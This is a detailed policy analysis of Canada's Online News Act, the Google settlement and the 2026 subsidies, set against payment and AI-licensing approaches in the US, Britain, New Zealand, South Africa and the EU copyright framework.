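News from Canadian and foreign outlets disappeared from Facebook and Instagram for users in Canada on 9 August 2023, according to a document published by the Foreign Interference Commission, a public inquiry. Rachel Curran, Meta's spokesperson on Canadian policy, later told a parliamentary committee that the removal "was our compliance" with the law (transcript on openparliament.ca). The government stopped advertising on both platforms in protest, then resumed in February 2025. Later that year, the CRTC said it would not act against Meta for blocking links, according to iPhone in Canada's *Ottawa Won’t Punish Facebook for Blocking News Links, Regulator Says* (2025).

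Some news still appears on Facebook and Instagram. Fifteen radio stations have complained to the CRTC that users share screenshots and clips of their stories there. The stations also say Meta has banned some of their pages but not their competitors', CFJC Today reports. They want the CRTC to force Meta to bargain, arguing that the Act sets no minimum volume of news, so even a small amount brings Meta under it (rdnewsnow). If the CRTC agreed, Meta would have to choose between bargaining and policing screenshots much more strictly. *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026), a late-November post on MediaPolicy.ca, a blog sympathetic to the Act, criticized the CRTC for leaving a legal challenge over such posts undecided for 290 days.

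### What the block cost publishers

The fullest evidence comes from the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group based at McGill University and the University of Toronto. It tracked Canadian outlets' social media accounts through the first year of the block and surveyed the public. Outlets lost about 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram. Other networks did not make up for the loss, so outlets' total social media engagement fell by about 43%. Small outlets were hurt in a way that national newspapers were not. According to The Tyee (2025), a Canadian online magazine, 212 local outlets, a third of those that had been active on social media, had become inactive.

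Only about a fifth of Canadians in the Observatory's survey knew of the block, and more than a third of users said they still came across news on the two platforms. Reuters reported in August 2023 that, according to estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb, the number of daily Facebook users in Canada and the time they spent on it had barely changed. This supports Meta's claim that it can do without news.

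The Observatory compared Canada with its own past rather than with another country. Meta had been showing its users less news almost everywhere, so Canadian outlets would probably have lost some engagement without the Act, though far less than 85%. Engagement is also a poor measure of income, because an outlet that stops using Facebook may still have readers who come to its site directly. Visits to outlets' own pages, which Calzada and Gil counted in Spain, would be a better guide to lost advertising.

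Most dollar estimates come from interested parties. Curran told the committee that Meta's free services had been worth more than C$230 million a year to Canadian publishers, and that Meta had also ended many private deals with them. If that figure is right, publishers lost more than twice what Google now pays them. Meta made a similar calculation in Australia, and in both countries it had an obvious reason to give a high figure. News Media Canada, the main publishers' association, still defends the Act, which suggests its members did not lose that much. But those members include the newspaper chains Postmedia and Torstar, which probably relied less on Facebook than small-town news sites did.

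Some recipients of Google's money told the CRTC's auditor in 2026 that they had "made more money" before news disappeared from some social networks, as quoted in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* (Geist, 2026). Geist, a law professor, has long criticized the Act, and the quotation doesn't show how many recipients felt this way.

### Google settles for C$100 million

Google also threatened to drop Canadian news, but it had more to lose than Meta because people use search engines to look for news. Government officials estimated that the formula in the draft regulations of September 2023 would require Google to pay about C$172 million a year and Meta C$62 million. In November, Google and the government settled on C$100 million a year for five years, indexed to inflation. That is 58% of the estimate for Google and 43% of the combined estimate for both companies.

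The final regulations followed in December and added a route to exemption that fitted the settlement, allowing a platform to meet the Act's conditions through a single agreement with a single collective of news businesses. Ministers had therefore agreed the price before they wrote the rule, and no arbitrator has ever assessed what news is worth to Google.

Google invited news businesses to identify themselves and organisations to apply to be the collective. More than 1,400 businesses responded. Google chose the Canadian Journalism Collective, which a group of publishers and broadcasters had founded in May 2024. The CRTC approved the exemption in October 2024, and Google paid the first C$100 million that December. The first outlets received money in March 2025, 21 months after Parliament passed the Act.

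In Australia the platforms chose whom to pay, but under the Canadian contract any business that meets the criteria can apply each year. According to a report cited in The Tyee, one strength of the arrangement is that its set rules stop platforms from picking winners and losers. The same report notes that some outlets lost the money they had earned from exclusive deals with the platforms. Google closed the Canadian version of News Showcase, its programme of payments to selected publishers, when it signed. Publishers therefore gain less than C$100 million a year from the settlement, but the size of the difference is not public because the old contracts are confidential.

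### How the money was shared

The collective divides the money among news businesses in proportion to the number of full-time staff they employ to produce original news for publication online. The regulations limit private and community broadcasters to 30% of the total and the public broadcaster, CBC/Radio-Canada, to 7%. By June 2026 the collective had distributed C$96.7 million for the first year to 445 businesses (Quintet, 2026, *Audit Reveals $60M in Google News Funds Paid Before Checks Were Done*).

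| First-year recipients | C$ million | Share of the money | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers and other publishers | 60.7 | 63% | None |
| Broadcasters other than CBC/Radio-Canada | 29.2 | 30% | 30% |
| CBC/Radio-Canada | 6.86 | 7% | 7% |

Both groups of broadcasters reached or nearly reached their limits, so a broadcast journalist probably brings in less money than a newspaper journalist.

Publishers receive about C$17,000 per journalist, according to Scire (2026) in *A government that 'gets it'*. Their total share is C$63 million, which implies about 3,700 journalists. Because that total is fixed, hiring 10% more journalists across the industry would cut the payment to about C$15,500 per journalist. Google's payment therefore rewards a newsroom for growing faster than others but gives the industry as a whole no reason to grow.

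The fund grew to C$102.5 million in 2026, while the number of recipients fell to 425. Legree (2026) reported in *News outlets received $60M under Online News Act* that the largest recipients included Postmedia with C$10.3 million, Bell Media with C$8.6 million, the broadcaster Corus with C$7 million and *The Globe and Mail* with C$4.1 million. These four received 29% of the money. Legree's publication is owned by Hill Times Publishing, which received about C$409,000 from the fund.

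### The auditor's report of October 2026

The Act requires an independent auditor to report each year on its effects. The first full report, published in October 2026, attracted attention for finding that the collective had paid out 60% of the first year's money, about C$60 million, before checking the hours of journalism that outlets had claimed. An accounting firm checked the claims before the remaining 40% was paid. It found that some outlets had counted freelancers, whom the rules exclude, or could not document their claims.

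Gabriel van Loon, a member of the collective's board, told Legree the board had done this deliberately because many newsrooms needed the money quickly. The collective had confirmed that each applicant was an eligible news business, he said, and it held back the other 40% so it could correct errors. It deducted overpayments from later payments or recovered them directly. Less than 0.1% of the first year's money, under C$100,000, has proved unrecoverable.

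The defence is persuasive if that figure is right, but the figure covers only money the collective failed to recover. The auditor withheld the totals for recoveries and write-offs to protect the outlets' financial information, so outsiders cannot tell how much the outlets overclaimed. The collective says it checked every application in detail before paying out the 2026 money.

There is still little evidence on whether the Act has improved Canadian journalism. According to the CRTC's earlier status report, the collective asked first-year applicants only for basic facts, such as their language and staff hours, so that it could pay them quickly. The auditor therefore lacked the data to trace how outlets used the money. The next report is due in the autumn of 2027.

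### The reported deal with Meta

Curran began promoting a settlement publicly in early 2026. On 18 November the news site Politico, citing an anonymous official, reported that Ottawa and Meta had nearly agreed one. The government had been close to a deal before its trade talks with the United States collapsed in August, according to the reports that the union Unifor later cited. MediaPolicy.ca summarised the rumoured terms:

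- Meta would let mainstream Canadian news back onto Facebook and Instagram.
- The government would see that Meta got an exemption from the Act, and Meta would pay nothing under it.
- Meta would start seeking licences to use the work of Canadian outlets, which it would choose itself, in its AI products.
- Meta would fund two administrators' salaries at the Canadian Journalism Collective.

The blog objected that this would restore the situation before the Act, when Meta chose which outlets to pay and largely dictated the price. Outlets that value free distribution above payment might still welcome it, especially the small ones that lost most of their audience on Facebook.

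The CRTC can exempt a platform only if it is satisfied that the platform's agreements compensate news businesses fairly. Exempting Meta without payment seems to fail that test, unless the CRTC accepted AI licences as compensation or the government rewrote the regulations. If Meta did get a free exemption, Google could object to continuing to pay C$100 million a year when its own exemption expires in October 2029.

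The American government disliked the Act, which gave Ottawa a reason to trade it away. Canada had already dropped a tax on digital services in June 2025 after the United States broke off trade talks over it. The culture minister, Marc Miller, would not discuss any talks with Meta, according to Global News' *Talks with Meta ‘confidential’ following reports of possible deal, Miller says* (2026). Earlier that month, Miller had told the broadcaster CTV that the Act and a related law on streaming "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped they would".

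Publishers' representatives played down the reports. After meeting Miller's office in August, News Media Canada's president, Paul Deegan, saw "zero evidence" of a move away from the Act (Legree, 2026, *News Media Canada sees 'zero evidence' of shift*). In November Deegan told MediaPolicy.ca that the few Canadians who knew the state of the trade negotiations were not talking. Members of Parliament on the heritage committee had meanwhile recommended that the government uphold the Act in those negotiations and consider updating it for AI.

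Unifor, which represents media workers, took the reports more seriously. Its president, Lana Payne, wrote to Miller on 2 December asking him to reject any deal without fair compensation (Unifor, *Standing up for the Online News Act*, 2026). She regarded anything below Google's C$100 million as a step backwards, though officials had expected only C$62 million from Meta in 2023. She also pointed to the closure of 142 local outlets in five years, but part of that period came before Meta's news block, so the figure cannot show how many closures Meta caused.

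### The budget of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the government presented a budget with a large cultural programme. *Prime Minister Carney highlights largest culture investment in Canadian history* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), the government's own summary, includes four news measures. The government proposed to keep paying a 35% tax credit on journalists' salaries and to open the credit to private radio and television newsrooms. It also proposed more money for CBC/Radio-Canada and for the Local Journalism Initiative, which places reporters in communities with little coverage.

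| Source of money | Amount (C$ million a year) | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Google, under its exemption | 102.5 in 2026, rising with inflation | 2029 |
| Tax credit, cost of the higher rate and of including broadcasters | About 100 on average for five years, then 85 | Higher rate ends after 2028 |
| Local Journalism Initiative | About 34 on average for four years, then 41 | No end date |
| Extra funding for CBC/Radio-Canada | 150 | After two years |

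The tax credit and the local reporting programme together cost about C$134 million a year, more than Google pays. *Ottawa boosts journalism tax credit by $501M, extends eligibility to broadcasters* (Karadeglija, 2026) gives the five-year cost of the credit. The local programme had been receiving C$19.6 million a year, according to the Government of Canada's ministerial briefing note *Federal support measures for civic journalism and local news*. Parliament still had to pass the budget, but Prime Minister Mark Carney's Liberals held a majority.

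The credit is already worth more to most publishers than the Google money. It refunds 35% of a journalist's salary, up to C$29,750. For a journalist who earns C$85,000 or more, a publisher receives C$29,750 from the state and about C$17,000 from Google. For one who earns C$60,000, it receives C$21,000 from the state and about C$17,000 from Google, which together cover about 63% of the salary. Google's total payment is fixed, while the public cost of the credit rises with each journalist hired.

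The credit reaches fewer businesses than Google's money. According to the trade publication Cartt, 140 companies claimed about C$71 million in 2024, an average of roughly C$500,000 each. Google's first-year money averaged C$217,000 across 445 businesses. Deegan acknowledged to Scire that the largest employers get most of the credit. To qualify, an outlet must employ at least two journalists who are independent of its owners, which excludes newsrooms run by a couple or a family. News Media Canada has asked the government to relax that rule.

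Geist reads the budget as a major reversal, in which taxpayers replace the "web giants" that were supposed to pay. Geist's total of C$1.5 billion includes C$600 million for audio and video producers and the C$300 million for CBC/Radio-Canada. The evidence for a reversal is strongest in streaming. In June 2026 the CRTC raised large streaming services' required contribution to Canadian programming from 5% to 15% of revenue. The government responded by promising C$600 million of public money and a new direction to the CRTC, and in July it said it would eliminate the payments altogether (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa to ‘eliminate’ streamers’ CanCon payments, provide government funding instead*).

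The pattern is less clear for news, because the tax credit is older than the Online News Act and the government began raising it long before 2026. In late 2023, a few months after Meta's block began, the government increased the rate from 25% to 35% and the maximum credit per employee from C$13,750 to C$29,750, at a cost of C$129 million over four years. Geist called this the first step towards a bailout for the Act. The increase, about C$32 million a year, replaced roughly half of what officials had expected from Meta, and Google's payments continued alongside it.

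### An Act that nobody has repealed

Parliament has neither repealed nor redesigned the Online News Act, so it has not corrected the law as Australia corrected its code. The reported deal with Meta would have changed the Act's effect without a vote. The budget justified the higher tax credit by the "greater stability" it offers a changing industry and did not suggest that the Act had failed. Ministers have added subsidies alongside the Act without changing its text, which is layering in Mahoney and Thelen's sense. The CRTC still administers the Act and, as CRTC (2026) set out in a June order, recovers its costs from the platforms the Act covers, currently only Google Search.

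Parliament could repeal the Act by an ordinary vote, but the recipients would lose Google's remaining payments. Google's agreement with the collective lasts only as long as its exemption from the Act, which repeal would end. About three annual payments remain after 2026, worth a little over C$300 million in total. The publishers and broadcasters that receive the money were already organised before the Act, though the collective that distributes it did not exist then. A government that wanted to repeal the Act quietly could wait for the agreement to expire.

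The new subsidies may weaken the coalition behind the Act. The Canadian Association of Broadcasters, the main private broadcasters' association, asked for the tax credit in its *CAB Pre-Budget Submission* (2026) and expected it to bring members about C$100 million a year. All private and community broadcasters together received C$29.2 million from Google. If the credit pays close to what they hope, broadcasters will have much less reason than newspapers to fight for platform payments. In its letter, Unifor thanked the government for the tax credit and the local journalism money but still asked it to make foreign companies pay.

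The credit's 35% rate was due to fall back to 25% on 1 January 2027. In its *Pre-Budget Consultations in Advance of the 2026 Budget* (2026), News Media Canada asked the government in April to keep the higher rate, and by November the government had agreed and added broadcasters. The deadline forced ministers to decide, but it also gave the beneficiaries a date to lobby around. The same may happen with the next deadlines. The higher rate now ends after 2028, the government must review the Online News Act by the middle of that year, and Google's exemption runs out in October 2029.

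## Countries that passed no payment law, 2019 to 2026

Canada's turn to public subsidy in 2026 could have been a reaction to the Online News Act, or it could have happened anyway. The United States, Britain, New Zealand and South Africa help separate these explanations, because publishers there made similar demands but none of the four passed a payment law. They are an imperfect control group, because most of the platforms are American and politicians elsewhere watched Australia and Canada before deciding.

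### The United States turns down a publishers' right

American competition law normally treats joint bargaining by rival companies as a cartel, but the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act would have let publishers negotiate with platforms together. Later versions added final-offer arbitration, as in Australia. Members of Congress have introduced versions of the bill since 2018. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it in 2022 and 2023, but neither full chamber voted on it. Meta said in December 2022 that it would consider removing news if the bill became law, eight months before it removed news in Canada.

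Senators had also asked the US Copyright Office whether the country needed a right like Europe's Article 15. The Office advised against one in June 2022. Its *Study on Ancillary Copyright Protections for Publishers* concluded that publishers already have significant protection and that their trouble paying for journalism does not seem to come from copyright. According to a statement that CCIA quoted approvingly, a new right would "likely be ineffective" while publishers depend on aggregators to be found. That prediction fits Axel Springer's experience in 2014 better than the experience of French publishers, who won contracts with the competition authority's help.

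Both sides cited the Copyright Office report in support of their positions. Munter and Reed, in *New Copyright Office Report Correctly Concludes News Publishers Enjoy Copyright Protections*, published by the newspaper industry's trade group, stressed that the report recognised unequal bargaining power as a major obstacle. The advocacy group Public Knowledge cited the report as an argument against the bargaining bill, which the group thought implied a new publishers' right.

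### California accepts a promise

California's legislature considered two bills in 2024. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wanted to make Google, Meta and other platforms negotiate payments with news outlets. Senator Steve Glazer wanted to charge platforms a fee, which would have raised about $500 million a year, and spend it on a tax credit for employers of journalists. Glazer could not find the two-thirds majority the fee required and shelved the bill in May. LAist, a public radio newsroom in Los Angeles, reported that Google spent a record $11 million on lobbying and that technology companies threatened to stop linking to news in the state.

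In August 2024 lawmakers dropped the Wicks bill in return for an agreement with Google. Press reports valued the agreement at between $125 million and $250 million. The lowest figure covers only new money for newsrooms. The Markup's *California tried to make Google pay news outlets* (2024) reached $175 million by adding the $10 million a year that Google was already giving in grants, and ABC News' *Google agreed to pay millions for California news* reached $250 million by including an AI research programme.

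The new money shrank within a year. CalMatters (2025), a nonprofit newsroom whose chief executive took part in the 2024 talks, reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had cut California's first payment because of a budget deficit. Google had promised only to match state money, so it could then cut its own contribution.

| $ million | Promised in August 2024 | Committed by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
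| State, first year | 30 | 10 |
| Google, first year | 15 | 10 |
| State, second and third years | 20 | 20 |
| Google, second and third years | 20 | 20, if it matches in full |
| Both, fourth and fifth years | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 125 | 60 |

Even the reduced sum was slow to reach newsrooms. In January 2026 the governor's budget proposal contained no further money, and no outlet had been paid, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans no new journalism funding* (2026). The state changed course that summer and funded two more years, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces $20 million in grant funding matched by Google* (2026). The first awards came on 23 November 2026, 27 months after the agreement. They totalled $18.75 million for 214 newsrooms, an average of about $88,000 each, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Applauds $18.75 Million for 214 California Newsrooms*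 (2026). The programme was still finalising grant agreements at that point. More than 60% of the chosen newsrooms have fewer than ten staff.

Wicks's spokesperson compared Google's conditions to its deal in Canada. In both places, Google pays a fixed sum into a common fund. If it stops paying in Canada, it loses its exemption and faces arbitration, whereas in California it faces only bad publicity. Although Canada and California have roughly the same population, Google pays Canadian outlets about US$73 million a year and the California fund $10 million, or $20 million if its older grants count. However, California's outlets kept their access to Facebook, while Canadian outlets lost theirs.

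### The tax credit without the platform fee

Two years later California passed half of Glazer's idea. On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed Assembly Bill 2222, which gives news organisations a refundable tax credit for employing journalists, so the state pays out even if the employer owes no tax. *California Legislature Passes Nation’s Largest Proposed Investment in Community News*, by Rebuild Local News, which sponsored the bill, lists the credit as $20,000 a year for each of the first five journalists, $15,000 for each one after that, $7,500 for part-timers and a further $15,000 for a new hire. A newsroom with ten full-time journalists would receive $175,000, and hiring an eleventh would add $30,000.

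The credits should cost more than $40 million a year, twice what the state and Google together put into the grant fund annually. The state funds them by ending a tax break on executive pay above $1 million, which affects companies of all kinds, and platforms pay no special fee. Publishers, broadcasters and journalists' unions all backed the bill. The credit covers tax years beginning from 2027 to 2031, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bill strengthening local journalism* (2026), so its beneficiaries will have to seek its renewal.

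California chose wage subsidies five weeks before Canada's government proposed to expand its own. New York had adopted a journalism credit in 2024, and Illinois and New Mexico also have them. None of these states had a payment law whose results could have disappointed them. A cause that Canada shared with these states, probably the loss of reporting jobs together with the platforms' resistance to paying, explains Canada's choice at least as well as the failings of its Online News Act do.

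### Britain lets a regulator write the rules

Britain voted for the EU copyright directive in 2019 but left the Union and chose not to carry it out, so British publishers have no equivalent of Article 15. In 2024 Parliament instead gave the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) new powers over the largest digital companies. They work in stages:

1. The CMA investigates whether a company has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity and a position of strategic significance there. If so, it can give the company "strategic market status" for five years.
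2. It can then impose conduct requirements on that activity, if they are proportionate, to secure fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency.
3. If the company breaks a requirement to trade on fair terms and the two sides cannot agree on a price, the CMA can, as a last resort, ask each for a final offer and choose one.

The last stage uses Australia's arbitration method, although the statute is not about news. The CMA, a British regulator, could therefore bring about payments to publishers without Parliament voting on a payment law, but it has not done so.

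The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google strategic market status in general search in October 2025 and imposed its first conduct requirement on 3 June 2026. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to give publishers effective control over the use of their search content in generative AI. Publishers can keep their articles out of AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its links, while staying in ordinary search results. Google's older control covered the training of its Gemini models but gave publishers no separate way to opt out of the summaries in search.

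Google must also credit publishers properly and tell them how often their material appears in AI features and how often readers click. The figures listed in the CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026) do not show how much Google earns, so a British publisher could not use them to repeat the Italian regulator's calculation, which starts from the platform's revenue.

The CMA expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers' position in negotiating content deals. Whether it does depends on how replaceable their articles are. If fifty outlets cover the same court ruling, one that opts out loses its link in the summary, but Google can write the summary from the other forty-nine, and readers who are satisfied with it still don't click. A publisher with an exclusive investigation has more to bargain with. The opt-out is safer than the refusal Axel Springer tried in 2014, because the publisher's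 ordinary search listing keeps its extract. A second rule, of 17 June, requires Google to rank results by objective criteria, including in AI features (CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026)).

The PPA, which represents British magazines, welcomed controls over single pages but regretted that the CMA had left out other recommendations. Google has nine months to build those controls, according to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights*. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Public Comment CMA Google SMS Proposed Conduct Requirements* (2026) had objected that the draft package left the sources of Google's market power alone. The CMA has not ruled out payment. Decision Marketing's *CMA forces Google to give publishers greater control* reports that it may bring forward further work on a "fair exchange of value" if Google's changes to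 search make that necessary.

### An inquiry into Meta's terms

Meta has no strategic market status in Britain, so the CMA could not impose conduct requirements when Meta announced new commercial terms in autumn 2026. The terms could let Meta collect content from the websites of publishers and other businesses that use its services, and use it in its own products, including AI features, without giving those businesses a choice. On 30 October the CMA opened an investigation under the Competition Act 1998, the ordinary law against abuse of dominance.

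Under that law the CMA must establish that Meta dominates a market and that its terms abuse that position (CMA, 2026). The French authority took a similar route against Google. The CMA can act quickly by ordering temporary measures to prevent serious harm. Meta had already moved the start date of its terms from 30 October to 20 November, and on 28 October it paused them to consult industry groups. Meta told reporters that it welcomed the chance to explain its approach (Stanciuc, 2026, *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers’ content for AI*).

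British publishers won that delay without a payment law, though Meta has only paused the terms. The CMA's board will consider its next proposals for strategic market status in spring 2027.

### New Zealand waits for Australia

New Zealand's Labour government introduced the Fair Digital News Bargaining Bill in August 2023, weeks after Canada passed its law. The government's listed evidence for the bill included two Australian documents, the competition regulator's 2019 inquiry and a 2022 review of Australia's bargaining code. It also included a decision by New Zealand's competition authority on letting news publishers bargain together, a permission American publishers had failed to get from Congress.

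Labour lost power that October. The parliamentary committee examining the bill could not agree on changes, but one amendment it explored was an early proposal to charge AI services for using New Zealand news. In July 2024 the new media minister, Paul Goldsmith, revived the bill with one large change, under which a minister would choose which platforms it covered, as in Australia (Ministry for Culture and Heritage's *Government taking action to support media sector*).

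New Zealand's timing was poor because Meta had already stopped paying Australian publishers, and the threat of designation, which had worked in 2021, had not made it resume. Canada had copied Australia's arbitration without the minister's discretion. New Zealand copied both, even though Meta had since found a way around the discretion. The Taxpayers' Union, a campaign group, made the critics' case more harshly in *Fair Digital News Bargaining Bill needs to meet its long-awaited end*, arguing that the bill left companies a choice between pulling out and "near-unlimited liabilities". Final-offer arbitration does limit those liabilities, though a platform cannot know the limit in advance.

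Google said in October 2024 that it would stop linking to New Zealand news and end its existing contracts with publishers if the bill passed. The government postponed the second reading the next month. In December Goldsmith's office confirmed the delay and said it would see how Australia's new legislation unfolded "over the next few months", as RNZ's *Fair Digital News Bargaining Bill officially put on hold* (2024) reported. Australia took another 20 months to pass its levy. The bill was still at the second-reading stage in August 2026, according to the New Zealand Parliament's *Fair Digital News Bargaining Bill* (2026). An election was due on 7 November, and the bill would survive only if the new Parliament reinstated it, as the incoming Parliament did in 2023.

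Because New Zealand held off on passing a payment law, it avoided a news block like Canada's, but it also received no payments from Meta and was left with Google contracts that Google had threatened to end.

### South Africa negotiates under a threat

South Africa's Competition Commission opened an inquiry into media and digital platforms in 2023. In its provisional report, published in February 2025, the Commission proposed that Google pay publishers R300–500 million a year for three to five years, and raised the possibility of a 5–10% levy on platforms that did not comply. The final report, published that November, included a negotiated package in which Google would provide R688 million (about US$40 million) over five years, along with support for small and community outlets.

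As in Canada, Google settled for well below the opening figure, at about R138 million a year, or 28% to 46% of the annual sum in the provisional report. Google had a reason to settle because the Commission can impose remedies after an inquiry, subject to appeal. This is the clearest difference from California, where lawmakers dropped the bill before the money arrived.

### Promises in trade agreements

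In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and regulations the administration considered unfair to American companies. NZ Herald soon reported that this had made the future of New Zealand's bill uncertain. Australia still passed its levy, but Canada gave up its digital services tax during trade talks.

Two Asian governments went further and made written commitments in trade agreements with the United States. Indonesia had a 2024 presidential regulation that told platforms to support news organisations through paid licences, revenue sharing or data sharing. It retreated from that rule in the agreement it signed in February 2026, which commits it not to require such support from American digital companies. Malaysia had only discussed a bargaining law. Its agreement of October 2025 rules out making American social media and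 cloud companies pay into a domestic fund, as well as digital services taxes that discriminate against American firms.

Malaysia's clause does not mention news, so a bargaining code might still be compatible with it. A levy like Australia's would be much harder to defend, because its proceeds go to a fund for domestic publishers. Malaysia thus gave up some of its options without having tried a payment law. A later government could abandon either promise, but it would have to weigh publishers' interests against tariffs on unrelated exports such as palm oil and electronics. Leaving the agreement could cost far more than any platform would have paid newspapers.

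American leverage became less certain the day after Indonesia signed, when the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs behind many of these negotiations. The administration still has other tariff powers, including the Section 301 investigations that Australia's critics have asked for.

### Private deals while legislators wait

Britain has kept the most options open. It has no publishers' right to defend, the EU court's limits on payment rules do not bind it, and its regulator can tighten the conduct requirements or move towards setting a price. The state could also easily change its opt-out. But publishers and platforms are already signing contracts, which can limit what a later law could achieve.

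Google has been offering publishers its own payments for using their content in AI. In a pilot programme, it puts AI-written overviews of articles in Google News and its Gemini chatbot, and asks publishers for broad rights over how it uses their content. Publishers that refuse lose the fees, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (2026). In September, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) described a scheme that Google had been quietly expanding. In October, Google acknowledged paying publishers whose content it uses to develop AI features (MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot*, 2026).

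A publisher short of money may sensibly accept a licensing contract, but the contract could weaken its position later. If a legislature created a new right over AI uses, a publisher that had already granted broad permission would have little left to license until its contract ended. Arbitrators could also use the prices in these contracts as a benchmark, as Google had wanted in Australia. Supporters of private licensing can reply that willing parties at least agreed to these prices, and that a publisher can refuse to renew.

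Refusing to renew an agreement works better for summaries, which draw on current articles, than for training. Google told the CMA that it could not feasibly remove content that had entered its models before a publisher opted out, so the British control will apply only to content Google has not already used.

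## How rules written in 2019 came to govern AI

British publishers got their control over AI summaries from a regulator in 2026. In the European Union, publishers' claims against AI companies depend mostly on the 2019 copyright directive, which legislators finished more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Article 15 of the directive gives publishers a right over online uses of their articles. Article 4 lets anyone copy works, including those Article 15 protects, for automated analysis unless the owner objects. The wording of both provisions hasn't changed since 2019, but AI developers, EU legislators and an adviser to the EU's highest court have applied them to chatbots, a kind of change that Mahoney and Thelen call conversion.

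### An exception for data analysis

Text and data mining means using software to find patterns in more material than anyone could read. A medical researcher might search 50,000 papers for mentions of a drug alongside a particular side effect. The software usually has to copy the papers first, and copying needs the copyright owner's permission, even if the researcher's university subscribes to the journals. In 2016 the European Commission proposed an exception to this requirement for research organisations. During the negotiations, legislators added a second, general exception that also covers companies.

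| | Research exception (Article 3) | General exception (Article 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations, libraries, archives and museums | Anyone |
| For what purpose | Scientific research | Any purpose |
| What they may copy | Works they have lawful access to | Works they have lawful access to |
| Whether the owner can refuse | No | Yes, by opting out |

The directive defines mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. Training a chatbot seems to fit, because it extracts patterns from text. Critics reply that a developer wants a product that can write similar articles, not information about the existing ones.

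Legislators knew that the rules would affect AI. Technology and research groups had argued in 2018 that European AI needed a broad copyright exception for text and data mining. But the obvious uses at the time were sorting, searching and classifying material, and few people expected AI to produce output that readers might use instead of the originals.

### How a publisher opts out

An owner opts out of the general exception by expressly reserving the right to mine a work. For material online, the reservation should be in a form that software can read. Publishers mostly use robots.txt, a file on a website that lists which bots (programs that visit and copy web pages) may visit which pages. A newspaper can disallow OpenAI's training bot while still allowing search engines. Since 2023 Google has recognised an entry that keeps a site's pages out of Gemini's training without removing them from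 Google Search.

The robots.txt file is only a request, which a bot can ignore. A publisher also has to know the bots' names, and new bots keep appearing. The file covers the publisher's own site but not copies of its articles elsewhere, and it has no effect on copying that has already happened.

It is also unclear which other kinds of notice count. In *Kneschke v LAION*, a photographer sued a German non-profit that compiles training data. The photo agency's website had terms of use, written in ordinary sentences, that prohibited automated copying. A Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that this might be enough, since software can now interpret ordinary sentences. In December 2025 the appeal court ruled against the photographer, partly because nobody had shown that software could do so in 2021, when LAION copied the picture.

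An opt-out rule lets developers copy any work that its owner has not reserved, and a developer loses very little when a single publisher opts out. Suppose a developer gains 1,000 from training on articles by 500 publishers but would lose only 0.5 if one of them opted out, because the others cover much the same events. A publisher acting alone could charge at most 0.5 for permission, while all 500 together could charge up to 1,000. To get close to that price, they would have to organise a joint opt-out.

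An opt-in rule, which requires developers to get permission first, would help publishers less than it seems. A developer could get most of the value by signing the cheapest hundred publishers, so publishers would have the same reason to undercut each other as German publishers had in 2014. Joint bargaining, as in Denmark, would probably affect the price more than the choice between opt-in and opt-out.

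### The AI Act builds on the opt-out

The EU's AI Act began in 2021 as a product-safety proposal that had little to do with copyright. After ChatGPT appeared, legislators added duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Two of the duties in the final Act of 2024 concern copyright:

1. The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting opt-outs under Article 4 of the 2019 directive.
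2. The provider must publish a summary of the content it used for training, following the Commission's template.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Act allowed the Commission to impose fines from August 2026, of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Neither duty requires a provider to pay anyone. The summary is too coarse for most publishers to tell whether a developer used their work. Under the template, large providers name the top 10% of internet domains by volume of content copied, so the list may include a national newspaper but omit a local news site.

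Legislators added these duties to an exception that developers were already relying on. They also came close to approving that use, because requiring model developers to respect opt-outs from the mining exception makes little sense unless the exception covers training. But the question was still open in July 2025, when Verfassungsblog (2025), a German blog on constitutional law, described a continuing debate over how the exceptions apply.

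### Training and retrieval

Publishers have two complaints about chatbots, which arise from different technical processes. Developers train a large language model on enormous quantities of text, which they usually copy into a dataset beforehand. The model repeatedly predicts the next word, and after each guess, software slightly adjusts the model's billions of numerical settings to improve later predictions. The finished model has no archive of articles to consult, but it can sometimes reproduce passages from its training text.

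A model that finished training in the spring contains nothing about an election in the autumn. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, fills the gap:

1. A user asks the chatbot about the election.
2. The system searches the web or an index of it and selects some pages.
3. It copies text from those pages into the model's input, next to the user's question.
4. The model writes an answer from that text, often with links to the pages.

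The model's settings do not change during any of this, so a page that the publisher withdraws drops out of new answers.

On the blog TechnoLlama, the copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz likened retrieval to an online search. In his 2026 post there, *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, he complained that Maciej Szpunar, the advocate general in the first EU court case on generative AI, had used "training", "grounding" and "RAG" interchangeably at the hearing. Szpunar's written opinion later distinguished sharply between training and retrieval, and most of its conclusions depend on that distinction.

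### A singer, a lake and some dolphins

Like Company, a Hungarian firm that runs several web portals, brought the case against Google in a regional court in Budapest. One of its portals, balatonkornyeke.hu, publishes free articles about Lake Balaton and earns money from advertising. Like Company alleged that Google's chatbot, first called Bard and then Gemini, had infringed its rights between June 2023 and May 2024. Bard also contributed to Google's French fine in 2024. Like Company does not claim copyright in the articles, so its case relies entirely on the publishers' right.

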